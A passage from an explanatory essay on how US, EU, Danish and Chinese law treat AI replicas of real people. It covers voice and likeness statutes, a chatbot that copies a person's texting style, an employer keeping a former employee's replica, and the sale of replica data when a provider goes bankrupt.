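A right that people can license but not sell keeps most of what makes property useful, and it could exist alongside the rights to inspect and correct. But the details of licensing matter a great deal for replicas. Under the same version of the bill, a licensed recording or transmission could stay in use after the licence ended, on the licence's terms. This is sensible for a finished film, which might otherwise need to be reshot when an actor's licence expired. A replica, however, produces new speech every day. If a court applied the clause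 to a replica that speaks in someone's voice, the replica could keep producing new speech in that voice after the licence ended.

### What the law covers in December 2026

The United States has no federal *right of publicity*, the right to control how others use one's identity commercially. According to the encyclopedia article *No Fakes Act*, protection varies from state to state, and the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law in July 2024.

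Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers simulated voices as well as real ones. It also applies to people who distribute tools whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. An older California statute forbids using a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products or advertising without consent, and New York has a similar law.

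Since January 2025, California and New York have also restricted contracts about replicas. Some contracts let somebody use a replica of a worker's voice or likeness in place of work the person would have done. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the worker had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. Actors campaigned for this rule, but it also covers other workers.

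A newer New York law does not cover replicas of real people. Since June 2026, it has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", which, as Ren points out, it defines as digital humans that nobody could recognise as an identifiable real person.

The NO FAKES bill would create a national right covering only voice and visual likeness. It defines a digital replica as a "highly realistic electronic representation" of either in a recording, image, audiovisual work or transmission. People could sue anyone who knowingly makes an unauthorised replica available to the public, or who offers a product designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. Exceptions would include news, commentary, scholarship, satire and parody.

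The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). The committee replaced the original text, but the U.S. Senate substitute opens its definition of a replica with the same words. On 30 September, Blackburn tried to pass the bill without a formal vote, which any senator can block. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reports that Cruz blocked it on free speech grounds. He asked whether the bill might cover satire from sites like The Onion, or the AI-generated videos that President Trump shares. Cruz had voted for the bill in committee and offered to keep working on it.

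Denmark is also still legislating. Its government introduced a bill on deepfakes of people's faces and voices in October 2026, following a broad political agreement in June 2025. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill would allow satire, parody and social criticism, except when they contain misinformation that seriously endangers others. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, hoped the law would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Someone had once turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent.

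Denmark's 2025 proposal would put the new right in the Copyright Act. Axelsson explains in *Owning the Self* that people could demand that a platform take down an imitation of them, and could claim compensation without showing harm to their reputation. A member of the Danish parliament, citing the copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, asked why a law meant to stop people sharing imitations belonged in a system that exists to support sharing through licences and payment (Folketinget, 2025).

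The objection is a good one, because Denmark doesn't need copyright to get imitations taken down. The EU's Digital Services Act covers the removal of any content illegal under EU or national law, including copyright infringements, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). A person who reports content must explain why it is illegal, which is much easier when a statute gives them a specific right. A personality right would make this as easy as a copyright-style one. The European Commission sent Denmark comments on the draft in February 2026, according to the European Commission IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026).

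Unlike these laws, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including their face and everyday text messages. People can ask what an organisation holds about them, have errors corrected, object to some uses and in many cases demand deletion.

Bonagiri and colleagues identify several limits of existing data protections. Someone who agrees to the processing of their data may not realise that a company will use it to simulate them. A wrong address in a database is easier to correct than a trait that a model has inferred and stored only in its internal numbers. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT gave a public figure the wrong date of birth. According to noyb, OpenAI said it couldn't correct the data. A company may also claim to be modelling a type of person, such as "workers like Maya", and then apply the results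 to Maya. Bonagiri and colleagues would therefore give people additional rights to know that they are being simulated, to inspect the main things a model infers about their minds, to dispute those inferences and to restrict where others use them.

Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also requires labels on deepfakes, which it defines as images, audio or video. Neither rule requires anyone to tell an interactor whether the original agreed to the replica.

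In April 2026 China's internet regulator published draft rules on "digital humans", mainly virtual figures that look human. The draft required clear labels and the consent of anyone whose personal information was used to make a digital human. China's Civil Code already forbids using technology to forge someone's portrait, and extends its protection of portraits to voices. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court applied the Code in the case of a voice actor whose audiobook recordings had been used in a text-to-speech product. The company that owned the recordings had licensed them for this purpose, but the court held that it couldn't license the actor's voice along with them. Daniel's employer is in a comparable position if it assumes that owning his emails gives it the right to imitate him.

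### A chatbot that copies only a person's style

Most of these laws deal with faces, voices and names, but many replicas consist only of text. Suppose Nadia, a nurse who isn't famous, texts entirely in lower case and answers every complaint with mock condolences. Tom, a former friend, fine-tunes a model on six years of her messages to him and sells access to it as "Grumpy Friend". The chatbot doesn't use her face, voice or name, but her sister recognises her within a minute of trying it.

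| Rule | Does it reach Tom's chatbot? |
|---|---|
| Tennessee, California and New York publicity statutes | No, they cover things like names, images and voices |
| California's judge-made right of publicity | Perhaps, if people can identify Nadia |
| NO FAKES bill | No, it covers voice and visual likeness |
| Danish bill | No, it covers body, face and voice |
| Copyright | Only the copying of her messages, not the style |
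| GDPR | Yes for the messages, less certainly for the finished model |
| EU AI Act | Users must know it is an AI, but Nadia gets no rights |
| Chinese personality rights | Perhaps, on a broad reading |

California is on the list twice because its courts protect more than its statute does. In 1992 a federal appeals court let Vanna White, the hostess of the game show *Wheel of Fortune*, pursue a claim over an advertisement that showed a robot in a wig, gown and jewellery next to the show's board. The advertisement didn't use her name or face, but viewers knew who the robot was meant to be. A way of writing could in principle identify someone too. But White was famous, and almost none of Tom's customers have heard of Nadia. Her sister's recognition is evidence, but it may not show that Tom is profiting from Nadia's identity.

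A Chinese case comes closer. An app let its users create AI companions, and many users based theirs on the same celebrity, using his name and pictures and teaching the companion what to say. The Beijing Internet Court held the company liable for violating his rights in his name and portrait, as well as his *general personality rights*, which protect dignity and freedom. It treated the companion as a virtual version of the whole person, including his personality traits. This reasoning could extend to a chatbot that copied only the traits, but this case also involved the celebrity's name and pictures, and Nadia's would involve neither.

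Data-protection law is Nadia's best option, because it concerns what Tom used to build the chatbot more than what the chatbot resembles. Her messages are personal data. Tom can't rely on the exemption for purely personal activities, which might have protected him if he had kept the chatbot for his own use, because he is selling it. Nadia could demand that he stop using her messages and delete them, but it is less certain that she could make him delete the model. In December 2024 Europe's data-protection authorities said that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, and that whether it counts as anonymous depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. Nadia's case is strong if "Grumpy Friend" repeats a story about her divorce, but weaker if the model has picked up only her sarcasm and her habit of writing in lower case.

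The protection also depends on how Tom made the chatbot. If he had instead written a page of instructions describing how Nadia texts, without quoting or naming her, the chatbot might sound much the same, but the GDPR would apply only if someone could work out whom he meant.

There are good reasons not to give people a property right in style. The Copyright Office's 2024 report advised against including artistic style in a federal law on replicas, and the case against owning a texting style is at least as strong. Thousands of people write in lower case, and friends pick up each other's phrases. If Nadia owned her texting style, she could threaten to sue a novelist who gave it to a character.

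A narrower rule would avoid this. Unlike the novelist, Tom fed a model one real person's private messages so that it could answer strangers as she would. A law could require permission to build such a model when the builder uses private messages or presents the result as that person, and still let anyone imitate the person's style. It still wouldn't cover Tom's page of instructions, but that is close to what good impressionists have always done.

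### When an employee leaves

Daniel's employer built a replica of him from his emails, manuals and project notes. He wrote them as part of his job, so the firm probably owns the copyright. The firm also holds the replica's stored memory, keeps any income the replica earns, and can switch it off. Daniel keeps the rights to his name, face and voice, and to whatever he wrote in his own time.

The law on departing employees has mostly dealt with what they can take with them. Employers can protect their trade secrets, but workers can generally use their skill and experience in their next job. Nobody had to ask whether the employer could keep a copy of that skill and experience. If Daniel's old firm keeps his replica, he can sell his judgement to a new firm while the old one goes on selling an imitation of it. The imitation may lower what he can charge, and its mistakes may damage his reputation.

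American law protects him least when the replica produces only text. If it gives customers advice under his name, he may have a claim under a state publicity statute or the federal rules against false endorsement. The California and New York contract rules protect him only if the replica uses his voice or appearance. Once the firm renames it "Pump Expert", he has few legal grounds to object, even if it still reproduces his reasoning exactly.

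In Europe he could object to the continued use of his data. The firm would then usually have to show compelling reasons that outweigh his interests. A Belgian case suggests the authorities might take his side. In 2020 the country's data-protection authority fined a company €15,000 for keeping a former managing director's email address active for more than two years after he left. A replica goes further than a mailbox because it also answers messages in the person's name. But the authority would still have to weigh the firm's legitimate need for technical knowledge it paid him to write down.

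The firm can meet most of that need without a replica. It could keep Daniel's documents in a searchable archive, with an assistant that quotes them, gives their dates and doesn't speak as Daniel. Customers would lose the replica's best guesses at what he would say about problems he never wrote about, but those are the answers most likely to misrepresent him. If both sides want to keep the replica, they could agree on a fee, an end date, the topics it may cover and Daniel's right to inspect and correct its answers.

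Bonagiri and colleagues also want people to be able to refuse a replica without losing access to work. Otherwise job applicants would have as little real choice as a tutor whose employer asks for a replica.

### When a provider fails

A company that runs replicas can also go bankrupt, and its creditors will want to sell its assets. No large replica service has publicly gone bankrupt yet, but the companion service Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Forty-two state attorneys general then objected to a sale of users' conversations, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

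In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said the service would keep running and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

Character.AI differs from the replica services discussed here because its users talk to characters, many of them fictional, so the data for sale comes mainly from interactors. If a replica provider failed, the sale could include interactors' conversations, the original's message archive, the messages of everyone who had written to the original, and a model that imitates the original. A user who dislikes a companion service's new owner can stop using it, but an original would also have to worry about what the replica said to other people.

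American bankruptcy law offers some protection. If a company promised in its privacy policy not to pass on customers' personal information, a sale that breaks this promise normally needs review by a privacy ombudsman and court approval. But many privacy policies allow a transfer if the company is sold, and customers accept this when they sign up. Data-protection rights survive a sale better in Europe, where the buyer takes on the seller's duties towards the people whose data it buys.

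The treatment of under-18s shows that a company can leave some people's data out when it sells a service, even late in a bankruptcy. A court could likewise require the buyer to get each original's agreement before restarting their replica.

Originals shouldn't count on this. Maya might insist on a clause that ends her licence if the provider goes bankrupt, but American courts generally don't enforce clauses that end a contract for that reason alone. It is safer to limit the data the provider holds. She could keep the full archive herself, let the provider retrieve only the passages it needs and have it delete old conversations every month, so that a buyer would acquire much less of her data.

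The same precaution helps if nobody buys the company and the service stops. Messages from Maya's clients would go unanswered, and she would lose any fine-tuned model that she couldn't export. With the archive, the prompt and a recent copy of the stored memory, she could build a replacement on another company's model within days. She would still have to test it before it wrote to anyone, because a different model given the same material may answer her clients differently.
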